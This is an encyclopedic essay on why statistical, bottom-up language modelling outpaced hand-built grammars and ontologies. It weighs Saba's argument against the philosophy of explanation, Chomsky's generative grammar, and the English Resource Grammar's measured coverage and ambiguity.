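# Bottom-up and top-down approaches to language modelling: why statistical learning from text succeeded where hand-built grammars and ontologies struggled

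## What top-down and bottom-up mean, and the argument about general principles

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for human language, for example those that translate, transcribe speech, answer questions or hold a conversation. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, in two broad ways. With a top-down method, they derive rules, categories or facts from general principles stated in advance. With a bottom-up method, they infer regularities from recorded examples of language use. Much of the effort went into top-down work for decades, but the large language models behind today's chatbots came out of bottom-up work.

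The main products of the top-down method are grammars and ontologies. A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of words. One rule of English might be that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, as in *the dog barks*. In computing, an ontology is a formal catalogue of kinds of things and relations, with axioms from which a program can draw conclusions. If the axioms include "dogs are mammals" and "mammals breathe air", the program can conclude that Rex, a dog, breathes air.

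Bottom-up work begins with a corpus, a body of text or speech collected for study or training, such as every article a newspaper printed in one year. A computer can use a corpus to build a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word. After *the dog chased the*, a decent model gives *cat* a far higher probability than *of*.

Grammars and ontologies are symbolic, meaning a person can open the file and read, for example, the rule about noun phrases. A modern language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Its knowledge is subsymbolic, because it is spread across billions of weights and no single weight stands for a noun phrase or a dog.

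### Saba's argument

Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, has given an unusually direct account of why the bottom-up method won. Saba (2023), in *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, set it out in a few sentences, which break down into these steps:

1. Scientific explanation proceeds either top-down or bottom-up.
2. The top-down direction works only where there are established general principles to start from.
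3. For language, and for the thought behind it, no such principles exist.
4. The bottom-up direction needs no such principles.
5. So the direction of work, and not the choice between symbols and neural networks, explains why language models succeeded where grammars and ontologies did not.

Saba states the first three steps. He leaves the fourth implicit, but the argument fails without it, because if learning from examples also required established principles, their absence would have defeated both methods. Lynch (2023) comes closest to stating it in *EAI Researcher*, an interview with Saba on his institute's website, by crediting the bottom-up method with working from scratch on whatever data it has. Saba (2023), in *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, concluded that the success of language models is "not a reflection on the symbolic vs. subsymbolic debate", and Saba (2024)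 repeated the phrase in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*. This conclusion matters to him because he favours symbols and wants to work bottom-up with them.

Saba's examples of top-down work include Noam Chomsky's universal grammar, the inborn knowledge that is supposed to let children learn a language; George Lakoff's theory that people use metaphor to build language on a stock of idealized mental models; and Richard Montague's treatment of English as a formal language like those of logic. He also includes two efforts to represent world knowledge: Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense, and John Sowa's work on knowledge representation. He writes that in every case there was "very little in terms of established knowledge" to start from. He gives no figures for how far any of these efforts fell short.

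Saba's wording of premise 3 shifts between different claims. In the papers, the problem is sometimes that no principles were established and sometimes that nobody agreed on them. He put it more bluntly to Lynch: "When it comes to language and the mind, we have nothing." Researchers may disagree about a principle that is true, and one group may build a good program on it. They may also know a great deal about, say, how English forms questions without having anything as general as a law of physics. The claim that we have nothing gives the conclusion the most support, but it is the hardest to defend.

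The four premises also do not fully support the conclusion. Even if all of them are true, they give a reason to expect top-down work to fail and remove one obstacle to bottom-up work, but they do not explain why bottom-up work succeeded. Researchers were counting words in text long before the counts led to anything like GPT-4, the OpenAI model Saba had in mind in 2023. Saba describes what worked as bottom-up reverse engineering of language "at scale", which makes scale a second possible cause.

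### What Salmon meant by the terms

For premise 1, Saba cites *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a long essay by the American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1925–2001). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, the essay first appeared in a 1989 volume that Salmon edited with Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science. Salmon borrowed the terms top-down and bottom-up from Kitcher. As Lange reports in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011), Salmon's bottom-up explanation describes the causes and hidden mechanisms that bring something about. His top-down explanation shows that the same thing falls under an extremely general principle that also covers many other facts.

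Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, illustrated the difference with a child's helium balloon on an aeroplane, which moves forward in the cabin when the plane accelerates for takeoff. One explanation is based on forces. The rear wall pushes on the air near it, making the air denser at the back than at the front, and the balloon, which has less inertia than the air it displaces, moves towards the thinner air. The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence, by which an acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field. Helium balloons rise in the earth's gravitational field, so this one moves forward in the accelerating cabin. Salmon thought both explanations were legitimate and neither was better in itself, though the boy with the balloon could follow only the first, which was a reason to give him that one. Lange notes that many other philosophers side with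 Einstein, whom they read as holding that only theories of the mechanism really explain.

Premise 2 is fair to Salmon, since an explanation that works by bringing facts under a general principle does need the principle. But his account does not support premise 4, because his bottom-up explanations also rely on principles. Lange's main example shows this. According to Archimedes' principle, a fluid pushes a submerged body upward with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. The bottom-up derivation starts from a definition of a fluid and from Newton's second law. These imply that pressure falls with height at the rate ρg, where ρ is the fluid's density and g the strength of gravity. For an upright cylinder of height *h* and end area *A*, the push on the bottom therefore exceeds the push on the top by *A*ρ*gh*, which is exactly the weight of the displaced fluid. The top-down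 derivation uses the conservation of energy. When a body of mass *M* rises by a distance *d*, fluid of mass *m* sinks by *d* to fill the space. The work done is *Fd* = *Mgd* − *mgd*, so the lifting force *F* is smaller than the body's weight by *mg*, again the weight of the displaced fluid. Only the bottom-up derivation shows how the fluid pushes, but it depends on Newton's second law, which is about as established and general as a principle can be.

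Salmon's account of the penny comes closer to Saba's usage. A penny conducts electricity because it is copper, copper conducts because it is a metal, and metals conduct because of how their electrons behave. Salmon calls this bottom-up because it starts with a particular fact and moves to more comprehensive theory. But someone had to establish each generalisation before anyone could cite it, whereas a language model in training has only sentences to work from.

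A larger difficulty is that Salmon was writing about explanation, while Saba is writing about engineering. For Salmon, the point of a bottom-up explanation is to "open the black box and expose its inner mechanisms". Saba complains that whatever a language model learns is buried in "billions of microfeatures", none of them meaningful alone, and that such models do not help us understand how language works. By Saba's own account, then, the great success of the bottom-up method is not an explanation in Salmon's sense, and premise 1 cannot support the argument by itself. The original debate was even further from engineering. The textbook chapter *The metaphysics of explanation* presents it as a dispute over whether explanation or causation comes first.

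A simpler point does carry over, that someone who writes a program's rules in advance needs the right ones. This is plausible without relying on Salmon, but it is weaker than premise 2, since the right rules need not be general principles. Lange sets a strict standard for general principles. On his view, the conservation of energy explains things only if it constrains what kinds of interaction there could be. If it merely happens to hold for gravity, electricity and each of the other interactions separately, it is a coincidence. By the same standard, a pattern found in every language studied so far would count as a principle only if something ruled out languages without it. Linguists may well have no principle of that kind, but it is much less clear that someone building a language program needs one. A spelling checker, for example, works well from a typed list of words that nobody derived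 from a theory of language.

### Three contrasts behind two words

The spelling checker is a small embarrassment for the terminology. People wrote its knowledge down, which sounds top-down, yet they started from no principle. In this debate the words top-down and bottom-up tend to cover three contrasts at once:

- whether people write the knowledge down or a program estimates it from data;
- whether the work starts from principles or from examples;
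- whether the finished system holds its knowledge in symbols or in the weights of a network.

Only the second contrast matches the definitions given at the start. Lynch merges it with the third by tying the top-down approach to symbolic AI and the bottom-up approach to subsymbolic AI. Saba merges all three in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He imagines two robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). One calculates from definitions of addition and multiplication that its designers gave it. The other has trained on many worked examples and keeps what it learned in a neural network. Saba calls the first top-down and theory-driven, and the second bottom-up and data-driven. But the robots differ on all three contrasts at once, so a difference in their scores would not show which contrast mattered.

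The history that Saba wants to explain has much the same defect. The disappointments on his list are mostly hand-written, principles-first and symbolic, and the successes are the opposite in all three respects. Saba concludes that one of these differences caused the outcome and another did not. To support that, he would need evidence from systems that combine features from both groups.

One such system is a parser trained on sentences that people have annotated. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Anna saw the man with the telescope*, either Anna or the man may have the telescope. An annotator decides which, and draws the matching tree using labels from a manual, such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase". The program counts how often each pattern occurs across all the trees. Suppose that 15 per cent of verb phrases consist of a verb, a noun phrase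 and a prepositional phrase, and 40 per cent consist of a verb and a noun phrase. Suppose also that 10 per cent of noun phrases consist of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. The tree in which Anna has the telescope uses the first pattern and scores 0.15. The tree in which the man has it uses the other two and scores 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. The remaining patterns are the same in both trees, so the parser picks the one in which Anna has the telescope.

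This parser's rules and probabilities come from example trees that people drew, using labels that linguists had already chosen based on a theory of phrases. A parser that stores the counted patterns is symbolic in form, while a neural network trained on the same trees is subsymbolic. Researchers can therefore use annotated corpora to test step 5 by keeping the sentences, labels and direction of work fixed, varying the form, and seeing whether accuracy changes.

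The opposite mixture combines a hand-built grammar with a statistical model that ranks its analyses. Linguists write the rules, and the grammar returns both trees for the telescope sentence because English allows both. Long sentences can have thousands of analyses, so the builders train a model on sentences labelled with the correct tree and use it to score the candidates. The rules are top-down and the preferences are bottom-up, and people can still read everything in the system except the model's numbers.

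| System | Source of the knowledge | What comes first | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built grammar | People write the rules | Principles | Symbolic |
| Hand-built grammar with statistical ranking | People write the rules; a program estimates the preferences | Principles for the rules, examples for the ranking | Symbolic, with numerical weights |
| Parser trained on annotated sentences | People draw the trees; a program estimates the rules | Principles for the labels, examples for the rest | Either |
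| Large language model | A program estimates it from text | Examples, apart from the designers' choices about the network | Subsymbolic |

A hand-built grammar can fail in two ways, for different reasons. It may return no analysis because it has no rule for the construction, as one would expect from premise 3. Or it may return the right analysis along with hundreds of wrong ones. In that case the rules are adequate, but the grammar lacks information about how often speakers intend each meaning.

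### Where evidence can reach the argument

Premises 2 and 3 can therefore be tested against the record of hand-built systems. Coverage figures for grammars, and the performance of Cyc and similar ontologies, can help show whether these systems struggled because of a shortage of general principles or because of more ordinary problems such as ambiguity, cost and the number of facts to write down.

Premise 4 depends on what engineers put into a language model before training: how they cut text into pieces, how they connect the network, and why they set it to predict the next word. Some of these choices may amount to assumptions about language, though perhaps much weaker ones than Chomsky's. The best test of step 5 would be to train symbolic and subsymbolic systems on the same text, and to measure the effect of adding more text and more computing power, since either could explain the success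 that Saba credits to the direction of the approach. Premise 1 concerns whether a program that predicts language well has explained anything about it, which benchmark scores cannot settle. Saba firmly holds that language models have not.

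## Generative grammar and the attempt to write it down for a computer

Noam Chomsky's work from the 1950s is the oldest on Saba's list of top-down efforts. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) defined the grammar of a language as a device that generates all of its grammatical sentences and no ungrammatical ones. *Generates* is used here in the mathematical sense, meaning that the rules specify a set of sentences, much as an equation specifies a curve. The research tradition that followed is called generative grammar.

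Such a grammar cannot be a list of sentences, because anyone can make an English sentence longer by putting *Anna thinks that* in front of it. But the grammar has to be finite, or nobody could learn or store it. Chomsky therefore asked what kind of finite rule set could cover an unlimited number of sentences.

### Why a finite-state device cannot produce English

The simplest candidate was a finite-state device, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that produces a word each time it moves from one state to the next. Its choice of word depends only on its current state. With a loop, even a small machine can produce infinitely many sentences, such as *the old man comes* and *the old old man comes*. Models that predict each word from the previous few belong to the same class, because the last few words can serve as the state. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956),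 Chomsky argued that no such machine can produce all and only the sentences of English.

The proof uses words that come in pairs, such as *if* with *then* and *either* with *or*. A whole sentence can come between the two words, and it may contain a pair of its own: *if either the trains stop or the roads flood, then the match is off*. Linguists call this centre-embedding, because the inner clause has parts of the outer one on both sides. The pair that opens last must close first, so *or* has to come before *then*.

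A sentence can open with *k* such words, each of them *if* or *either*. There are 2ᵏ possible openings, and each needs a different series of closing words. A machine with fewer than 2ᵏ states must reach the same state after two different openings. It then allows the same continuations for both, although a continuation that is right for one is wrong for the other. A machine with 1,000 states therefore cannot distinguish all 1,024 openings of ten words, and a larger machine fails on a longer opening. Since the rules of English set no limit on nesting, every finite-state machine gets some sentences wrong.

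Chomsky conceded that a sentence with ten nested pairs would be strange, but he counted such sentences as grammatical because the simplest rules for *if* and *either* allow them. Capping the nesting would make a finite-state grammar possible, though he thought it would be so complex that it would be little better than a list. Kenneth Church, who helped to bring statistical methods back into language processing around 1990, approached the question as an engineer. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he noted that it is hard to find more than two or three levels of centre-embedding in a corpus. At three levels, a finite-state machine has only eight openings to tell apart. Church also reported that attempts to capture unusual long-distance links tended to break more cases than they fixed.

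Both men can be right, because the proof concerns the set of all possible English sentences, not how often a finite-state program will make mistakes on newspaper text. Chomsky also concluded, more broadly, that the statistics of word sequences do not help explain grammar. His best-known example was *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*.

### A small phrase-structure grammar

Chomsky's second candidate, phrase-structure grammar, groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A shortened version of his example has six rules. The arrow means "rewrite as", NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, T for article and N for noun.

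1. Sentence → NP VP
2. NP → T N
3. VP → Verb NP
4. T → *the*
5. N → *man* or *ball*
6. Verb → *hit* or *took*

To produce *the man hit the ball*, start with the symbol Sentence and rewrite one symbol at a time:

- Sentence
- NP VP (rule 1)
- T N VP (rule 2)
- T N Verb NP (rule 3)
- *the* N Verb NP (rule 4)
- *the man* Verb NP (rule 5)
- *the man hit* NP (rule 6)
- *the man hit* T N (rule 2)
- *the man hit the* N (rule 4)
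- *the man hit the ball* (rule 5)

The steps also show the structure of the sentence. *Hit the ball* is a phrase because it comes from a single symbol, VP. No single symbol produces *man hit*, so it is not a phrase.

These rules produce eight sentences, including *the ball took the man*, which is grammatical but unlikely. Adding the rule Sentence → *if* Sentence *then* Sentence makes the number infinite. A single *if* gives 8 × 8 = 64 further sentences, and the rule can apply again inside its own output. This one line of phrase-structure grammar therefore allows nesting to any depth, which no finite-state machine can handle. A program can check the nesting with a stack, a memory from which the last item stored is the first to come out. It stores each *if* and removes one whenever a *then* arrives.

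Chomsky generalised the comparison in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), which studies a series of increasingly tight restrictions on rules. Computer scientists call the result the Chomsky hierarchy, in which each type of grammar corresponds to a type of machine.

| Type | Name | What a rule may do | Memory that the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regular, or finite-state | Add a word and move to the next state | A fixed amount |
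| 2 | Context-free | Rewrite one symbol, whatever stands next to it | A stack of unlimited depth |
| 1 | Context-sensitive | Rewrite one symbol in a stated context | An amount proportional to the length of the sentence |
| 0 | Unrestricted | Rewrite any string as any other | Unlimited |

In 1956 Chomsky objected that phrase-structure rules made the description of English clumsy, though he did not know whether English lay beyond them in principle. His analysis of English verbs shows what he wanted instead. He derived forms such as *takes*, *had taken*, *is taking* and *would have been taking* from one formula: a tense, then optionally a modal verb such as *will*, then optionally *have* plus the ending *-en*, then optionally *be* plus *-ing*, then the main verb. Each ending then moves onto the verb to its right, so Past + *have* + *-en* + *be* + *-ing* + *take* becomes *had been taking*. With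 two tenses and three optional parts, the formula produces 16 patterns.

The last step moves parts of the sentence around, which his phrase-structure rules could not do, so he added a third kind of rule, the transformation. One transformation turns the structure behind *the man ate the food* into the structure behind *the food was eaten by the man*, so the grammar does not need a separate account of passive sentences. This is real knowledge about English, which counts against Saba's remark that we have nothing, but it is not a principle of language in general.

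### Universal grammar and Montague's logic

From the 1960s Chomsky argued that children must be born with a universal grammar, because they end up with a rich grammar after hearing only a limited sample of speech. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Around 1980 he gave universal grammar a more definite form, called principles and parameters. The principles are the same for all languages, and the parameters are like switches that each language sets one way or the other. In English a verb comes before its object and a preposition before its noun, while in Japanese both come after. If one switch controls both orders, a child who learns one from a few short sentences can infer the other. Twenty independent switches would allow about a million grammars. But linguists never agreed on a list of switches, and many of the proposed ones turned out to have exceptions.

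In the 1990s Chomsky changed direction again with the minimalist programme, an inquiry into how little has to be specific to language. Its central operation, Merge, combines two items into a unit. *The* and *ball* make *the ball*, which merges with *hit* to make *hit the ball*. Most of the differences between languages then have to come from the properties of individual words. This may be a good theory of what is special about human beings, but it offers very little to someone writing a program, because Merge will combine almost anything and the programmer still has to write the long list of what English permits.

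Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague showed how to translate English sentences into formulas of logic step by step, with one rule of meaning for each rule of grammar. In a simplified version, *every* takes two properties P and Q and gives the formula ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)), "for every x, if x is P then x is Q". With *dog* for P and *barks* for Q, *every dog barks* becomes ∀x (dog(x) → barks(x)). The method also accounts for sentences with two readings. *Every student read a book* has one formula in which each student may have read a different book, and another in which they all read the same book. However, Montague's rules covered only small fragments of English, and he mostly left word meanings unanalysed, so dog(x) does not imply that x has four legs.

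Most of this work was a theory of human knowledge or of meaning, not a method for building software. In 1956 Chomsky set out to explain how a speaker can produce and understand new sentences and reject ungrammatical ones. Dan Flickinger, a linguist long based at Stanford, has spent three decades on a grammar that runs on a computer. Flickinger's *HPSG Tutorial, Part 2* (2017) lists separate aims for a linguistic theory and an implementation. A theory should state general principles, make falsifiable predictions, hold across languages and be simple. An implementation should encode principles too, but it also has to cover the phenomena, analyse them accurately, limit ambiguity, run fast and be maintainable. A theory can therefore be true but of little use to a programmer. A grammar built to run on ordinary text is a fairer test of premise 3, Saba's claim that there are no established principles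 to start from.

### The English Resource Grammar

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is the best documented attempt. A group at Stanford began it in 1993, and it was first used in Verbmobil, a German project to translate spoken conversations about meetings and travel. The ERG follows head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG), a theory that Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag developed in the 1980s and 1990s. HPSG is generative in the broad sense that it aims to give explicit rules for all and only the sentences of a language, but it does not use transformations.

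HPSG keeps the rules general and puts most of the information in the dictionary. Every phrase has a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, and a general principle passes the head's main properties up to the phrase. The dictionary lists *hit* as a verb that needs a noun phrase after it. One rule combines any head with whatever its entry requires, so the same rule builds *hit the ball*, *in the box* and *proud of Anna*. The toy grammar above would need a separate rule for each. Entries that behave alike share a lexical type, a set of grammatical properties much more specific than "noun" or "verb". The ERG also gives each analysis a logical formula similar to Montague's, but the formula can leave open whether all the students read the same book.

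These principles are general enough to use for many languages. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) describes an archive of 23 HPSG grammars, five of them with broad coverage, for 17 languages from eight families. Experts still had to write the language-specific parts of each grammar.

The work was slow. In 2000, Copestake and Flickinger estimated in *An open source grammar development environment and broad-coverage English grammar using HPSG* that the grammar had taken about eleven person-years so far. It could then produce meaning representations for about 83 per cent of some 10,000 transcribed Verbmobil utterances. Only four people had ever been in a position to do large-scale work on its core. A software team can usually split a program into parts that don't depend on each other's internal details, but Copestake and Flickinger found this hard to do with a grammar. A feature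 added to describe questions may turn out to matter for word endings. Linguists welcome such connections, but because of them everyone working on the grammar has to understand nearly all of it.

They concluded that grammar writing is inherently difficult because it models something that is "not at all well understood". Of the statements by people who built such systems, this comes closest to Saba's premise 3. However, they meant it as a reason for frequent redesign within a framework they kept, not as a sign that they had started without principles.

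### The 2004 test

Four years later the ERG's developers tested it on text they had not prepared it for. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues drew 20,000 strings at random from the written part of a large collection of British English. Most were sentences, but some were headings, addresses and the like. The grammar had 77 phrase-structure rules and about 10,500 dictionary entries, many of which came from work on appointments and customer emails.

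The dictionary contained every word in 32 per cent of the strings, or about 6,400. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57 per cent of those, and for 83 per cent of the strings it parsed, its analyses included a correct one. It therefore parsed about 18 per cent of the whole sample and had a correct analysis for about 15 per cent.

The 15 per cent is harsh, because the researchers set aside the other 68 per cent of the strings without trying to parse them. This version could cope with unknown names and numbers but not with other unknown words, so a single missing noun was enough to rule a string out. The more interesting failures are in the strings whose words were all in the dictionary. Baldwin and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure by rewriting the sentence as little as possible until the grammar could parse it. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent:

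- missing dictionary information, 40 per cent;
- missing constructions, 39 per cent;
- strings that were ungrammatical or were not really sentences, 11 per cent;
- errors in preparing the text, 4 per cent;
- sentence fragments such as *Small world*, 4 per cent;
- a parser that ran out of room before it finished, 4 per cent.

Gaps in the dictionary were usually words listed with only some of their uses, such as *table* as a noun but not as a verb. Less often, an expression such as *take off* was missing. The builders already knew that the grammar lacked some constructions, such as calling someone by name in the middle of a sentence. It missed others because they had written rules too strictly, particularly for phrases joined by *and*. A few constructions, such as *He's a hell of a nice guy*, had never occurred to them.

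Repairing every missing construction would have rescued at most 0.39 × 0.43 × 0.32 of the sample, or about 5 per cent. (Baldwin and colleagues give 12 per cent, apparently because they left out the 0.43, the share of strings that failed to parse.) Adding missing words could have rescued far more, and they recommended starting with nouns. Even nouns need careful entries in a grammar this precise. English allows *an accumulation of debt*, *an interest in photography* and *the belief that Kim slept*, but the three endings are not interchangeable, so someone has to record which endings each noun takes.

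Most of this does not seem to come from a shortage of general principles. Learning that *table* can be a verb does not require a deeper theory of language. The missing constructions fit Saba's account better, since a complete theory might have predicted them, but *a hell of a nice guy* looks more like a fact that someone has to notice than a consequence of a general principle.

### Twenty years of additions

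The builders kept adding such facts. The table combines the sizes from the 2004 test with those in *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024).

| Version | Syntactic rules | Lexical types | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 77 | about 600 | 10,500 |
| 2014 | 210 | 1,250 | 38,000 |
| 2018 | 250 | 1,400 | 40,000 |
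| 2024 | 300 | 1,400 | 45,000 |

Oepen and Flickinger (2019), in *The ERG at MRP 2019*, estimated that the English Resource Grammar (ERG) had taken more than thirty person-years of work, including work on its accompanying collection of analysed sentences. By then the ERG could also handle unknown words. A statistical program guesses the word's part of speech, and the grammar creates a temporary entry for it. Part of the gain in coverage since 2004 therefore came from a bottom-up component.

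HPSG starts from about half a dozen general patterns, such as a head with its subject or a head with its complement. According to Flickinger's 2024 breakdown, only about 80 of the 300 constructions are variants of these patterns. Another 70 deal with coordination, 40 turn one kind of phrase into another, 35 handle fragments, and 30 build compounds such as *hotel reservation* and *long-eared*. The general principles held up when applied to English text, but covering that text also required a great many specific rules.

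In 2024 the grammar found an analysis for 1,911 of 1,993 sentences in one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus, a coverage of 95.9 per cent. Coverage stayed above 96 per cent for sentences of up to 35 words and fell to about 76 per cent for those of 41 to 50. The builders had used *Wall Street Journal* text to develop the grammar, so this was a much easier test than the one in 2004. Oepen and Flickinger put coverage of standard corpora in general at 85 to 95 per cent.

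Flickinger also ran the grammar on the example sentences in *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, a reference work of some 1,800 pages by Rodney Huddleston and Geoffrey Pullum. It parsed 13,405 of the 14,150 grammatical examples, or 94.7 per cent. These sentences average only eight words, against nearly 21 in the newspaper, but Huddleston and Pullum chose them to illustrate every corner of English. Some ordinary constructions were still missing after thirty years:

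- paired comparatives, as in *The harder the task, the more she relished it*;
- gapping, which leaves out a repeated verb, as in *I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat*;
- commands with a subject, as in *Nobody move*;
- coordination of unlike parts, as in *because it's too long or for some other reason*;
- a topic followed by a full sentence, as in *Garlic, I eat it and pretty soon my stomach's upset*.

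The reference grammar, an 1,800-page work by two expert grammarians, also had gaps. It does not describe the pattern in *The best thing to do is buy a new bicycle*, where *buy* has no *to*. Flickinger put the frequency of that pattern at one sentence in 3,000 in a large American corpus, which is common enough that any reader of a few novels will have met it.

The collection of analysed sentences, called the Redwoods Treebank, gives an idea of how many constructions are rare. In 2024 it held about 114,000 sentences, or 1.5 million words. The construction that joins a head to its complement occurs 557,081 times. All 300 constructions occur at least once, but 30 occur fewer than ten times, and the one for spelled-out years, as in *January eleventh, two thousand three*, occurs twice. About 240 of the 1,400 lexical types never occur. The treebank contains only sentences that the ERG can analyse,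 so it cannot show how many constructions still have to be written. Those are probably rare too, and each will take an expert time to write and improve coverage very little.

### Coverage is not accuracy

Coverage is the share of sentences for which a grammar produces at least one analysis, right or wrong. A grammar that allowed any words in any order would have 100 per cent coverage and be useless. To measure accuracy, somebody has to check whether the analyses include a correct one. The figures Flickinger gave in 2017 show how far coverage and accuracy can differ.

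| Type of text | Some analysis | A correct analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduling | 96.8% | 93.8% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 93.4% | 84.9% |
| Wikipedia | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Chemistry papers | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Technical manuals | 86.8% | 61.9% |

The gap is three points for conversations about meetings, the ERG's original subject, and 25 for technical manuals. The correct share rose with later versions, from 88 to 93 per cent on *Wall Street Journal* text between the 2014 and 2018 grammars, according to Flickinger. Part of that improvement came from a better tool for annotators. The old one showed them only the 500 top-ranked analyses of a sentence, and the correct one was sometimes ranked lower.

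More coverage can also make a grammar less precise. The 2014 version had no general rule for compounds with a plural first noun, so it correctly rejected *flowers garden*, but it also wrongly rejected *systems analyst* and *weapons production* unless someone had listed the first word specially. The 2018 version has a general rule, which helped to analyse 1,055 items in the treebank but also accepts *flowers garden*. English speakers evidently follow some finer distinction, but nobody had stated it well enough to write down. This small case fits premise 3 better than most of the failures in 2004.

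Even people who work with the ERG sometimes confuse coverage with accuracy. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grammar will parse 94 per cent of reasonably well-edited text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) calls the same figure "average accuracy".

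Both groups used the ERG, which began thirty years ago as part of a translation system, to study the writing of large language models. The grammar suits this work because it is precise and its constructions are named. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted the constructions in *New York Times* articles and in imitations by six models, and found that the human journalists differed more from one another than from the models. Gude and colleagues found that newer models, trained to follow instructions, use a narrower range of constructions and word types than older ones and write sentences that are easier to parse.

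### Too many analyses

A larger problem is that even a correct grammar can give one sentence several analyses. *Anna saw the man with the telescope* has two, as the previous section explained, and adding *in the park* raises the number to five. *With the telescope* can attach to *saw* or *man*, and *in the park* can attach to *saw*, *man* or *telescope*. One of these six combinations is impossible, because when *with the telescope* attaches to *saw*, *in the park* cannot attach across it to *man*.

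The count for longer sentences follows from the same restriction. When a phrase attaches to a word, the words between the two close to further attachments, and the noun inside the new phrase opens. *Saw the man* starts with two open words. If the first phrase attaches to *saw*, two words are open afterwards, and if it attaches to *man*, three are. The second phrase therefore has 2 + 3 = 5 possibilities. Carrying on in this way gives 14 analyses for three phrases and 42 for four. For a verb, an object and *n* prepositional phrases the number is

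(2*n* + 2)! / ((*n* + 1)! (*n* + 2)!)

which belongs to a sequence known as the Catalan numbers. Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, pointed this out in 1982 and confirmed the sequence with a working parser, up to a sentence with 4,862 analyses. Their own example, *Put the block in the box on the table*, has only two analyses despite its two phrases, because *put* needs one of them to state where the block goes.

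All 42 analyses obey the rules of English, so a better grammar would not remove them or determine who has the telescope. Readers seldom notice more than one or two, because they know what people do with telescopes and where parks are.

The ERG produced many analyses even for ordinary text. In the 2004 test, strings of 10 to 20 words had 64 analyses on average. If only one of 64 is correct, a program that picks at random will be right less than 2 per cent of the time. One sentence from the Verbmobil material, a routine remark about arranging another meeting within two weeks, had 128 analyses. Sentences from tourism brochures averaged 187, at a length of about 13 words. Adding a rule so that the grammar can parse one more sentence may also add analyses to many others.

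A grammar therefore needs preferences as well as rules, and the ERG's developers derived these preferences from examples. For each sentence in the treebank, an annotator answers simple questions, such as whether *crop* is a noun or a verb, and each answer eliminates some of the analyses. If every answer removed half, six answers would reduce 64 analyses to one. The developers then use the chosen and rejected analyses to train a statistical model that ranks the possible analyses of a new sentence.

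In 2019 Oepen and Flickinger compared the ERG, with its ranking model, against parsers that had learned everything from annotated sentences. Each program produced simplified graphs of sentences' meanings in two formats, and its score combined the share of its graph elements that were correct with the share of the correct elements it found. The ERG scored 96.1 per cent in one format and 95.2 in the other, compared with 95.5 and 94.5 for the best learned parsers. On 100 sentences from *The Little Prince*, which is quite unlike the newspaper text in the training data, the ERG's lead grew to 2.3 points in the first format and 3.1 in the second. Explicit rules seem to have helped more when the text differed from the training examples.

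The contest favoured the ERG in one respect, because the correct answers came from its own treebank and followed its conventions. It also helped the learned parsers, because although they contained almost no hand-written linguistic knowledge, they learned from analyses that the ERG had produced and annotators had checked.

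## Cognitive linguistics: frames, metaphors and constructions

People know who has the telescope because they know what telescopes are for. Generative grammarians treated that kind of knowledge as separate from grammar. In the 1970s several linguists in California decided that this separation was a mistake and founded cognitive linguistics, which explains grammar through meaning, experience and general mental abilities. Saba, citing a 1987 book by George Lakoff, lists the school among top-down failures, a label that fits some of its work much better than the rest.

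### Three departures from generative grammar

Lakoff, Charles Fillmore and Ronald Langacker all started as generative grammarians. In *The Case for Case* (1968), Fillmore proposed that every language draws on a short list of roles, which he called deep cases. In "The janitor opened the door with a key", for example, the janitor has the Agentive role, the door the Objective and the key the Instrumental. The roles did not depend on the particular verb and were supposed to determine where each phrase could stand in a sentence.

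*FrameNet at 25* (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024) describes three problems with the roles. Nobody could settle how finely to divide them or find reliable tests for telling them apart, and phrases did not match roles one to one. In *Anna sold Ben the book*, for example, Anna is both the person who acts and the person the book comes from. Fillmore wrote that "there were just too many things I could not account for," and in 1977 he compared his theory to a filing system in which the box marked "miscellaneous" holds more than all the others.

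So far this supports Saba, because a linguist stated a general principle in advance and it failed on ordinary verbs. But Fillmore then began to describe meanings one situation at a time instead of looking for a better principle. Boas and colleagues themselves call this a move from top-down to bottom-up analysis.

In the 1960s, Lakoff tried to derive the grammar of a sentence from a logical formula for its meaning. He gave this up partly because of experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A logical predicate such as bird(x) is either true or false, so it cannot represent one bird being a better example than another.

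Langacker held that grammatical patterns have meanings of their own. One can send a parcel to Anna or to Berlin, but although *send Anna a parcel* is fine, *send Berlin a parcel* sounds wrong unless Berlin stands for people, such as an office there. The pattern without *to* seems to require somebody who can receive the parcel, and a rule that merely swaps the two phrases does not capture this requirement.

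### Idealized models and metaphors

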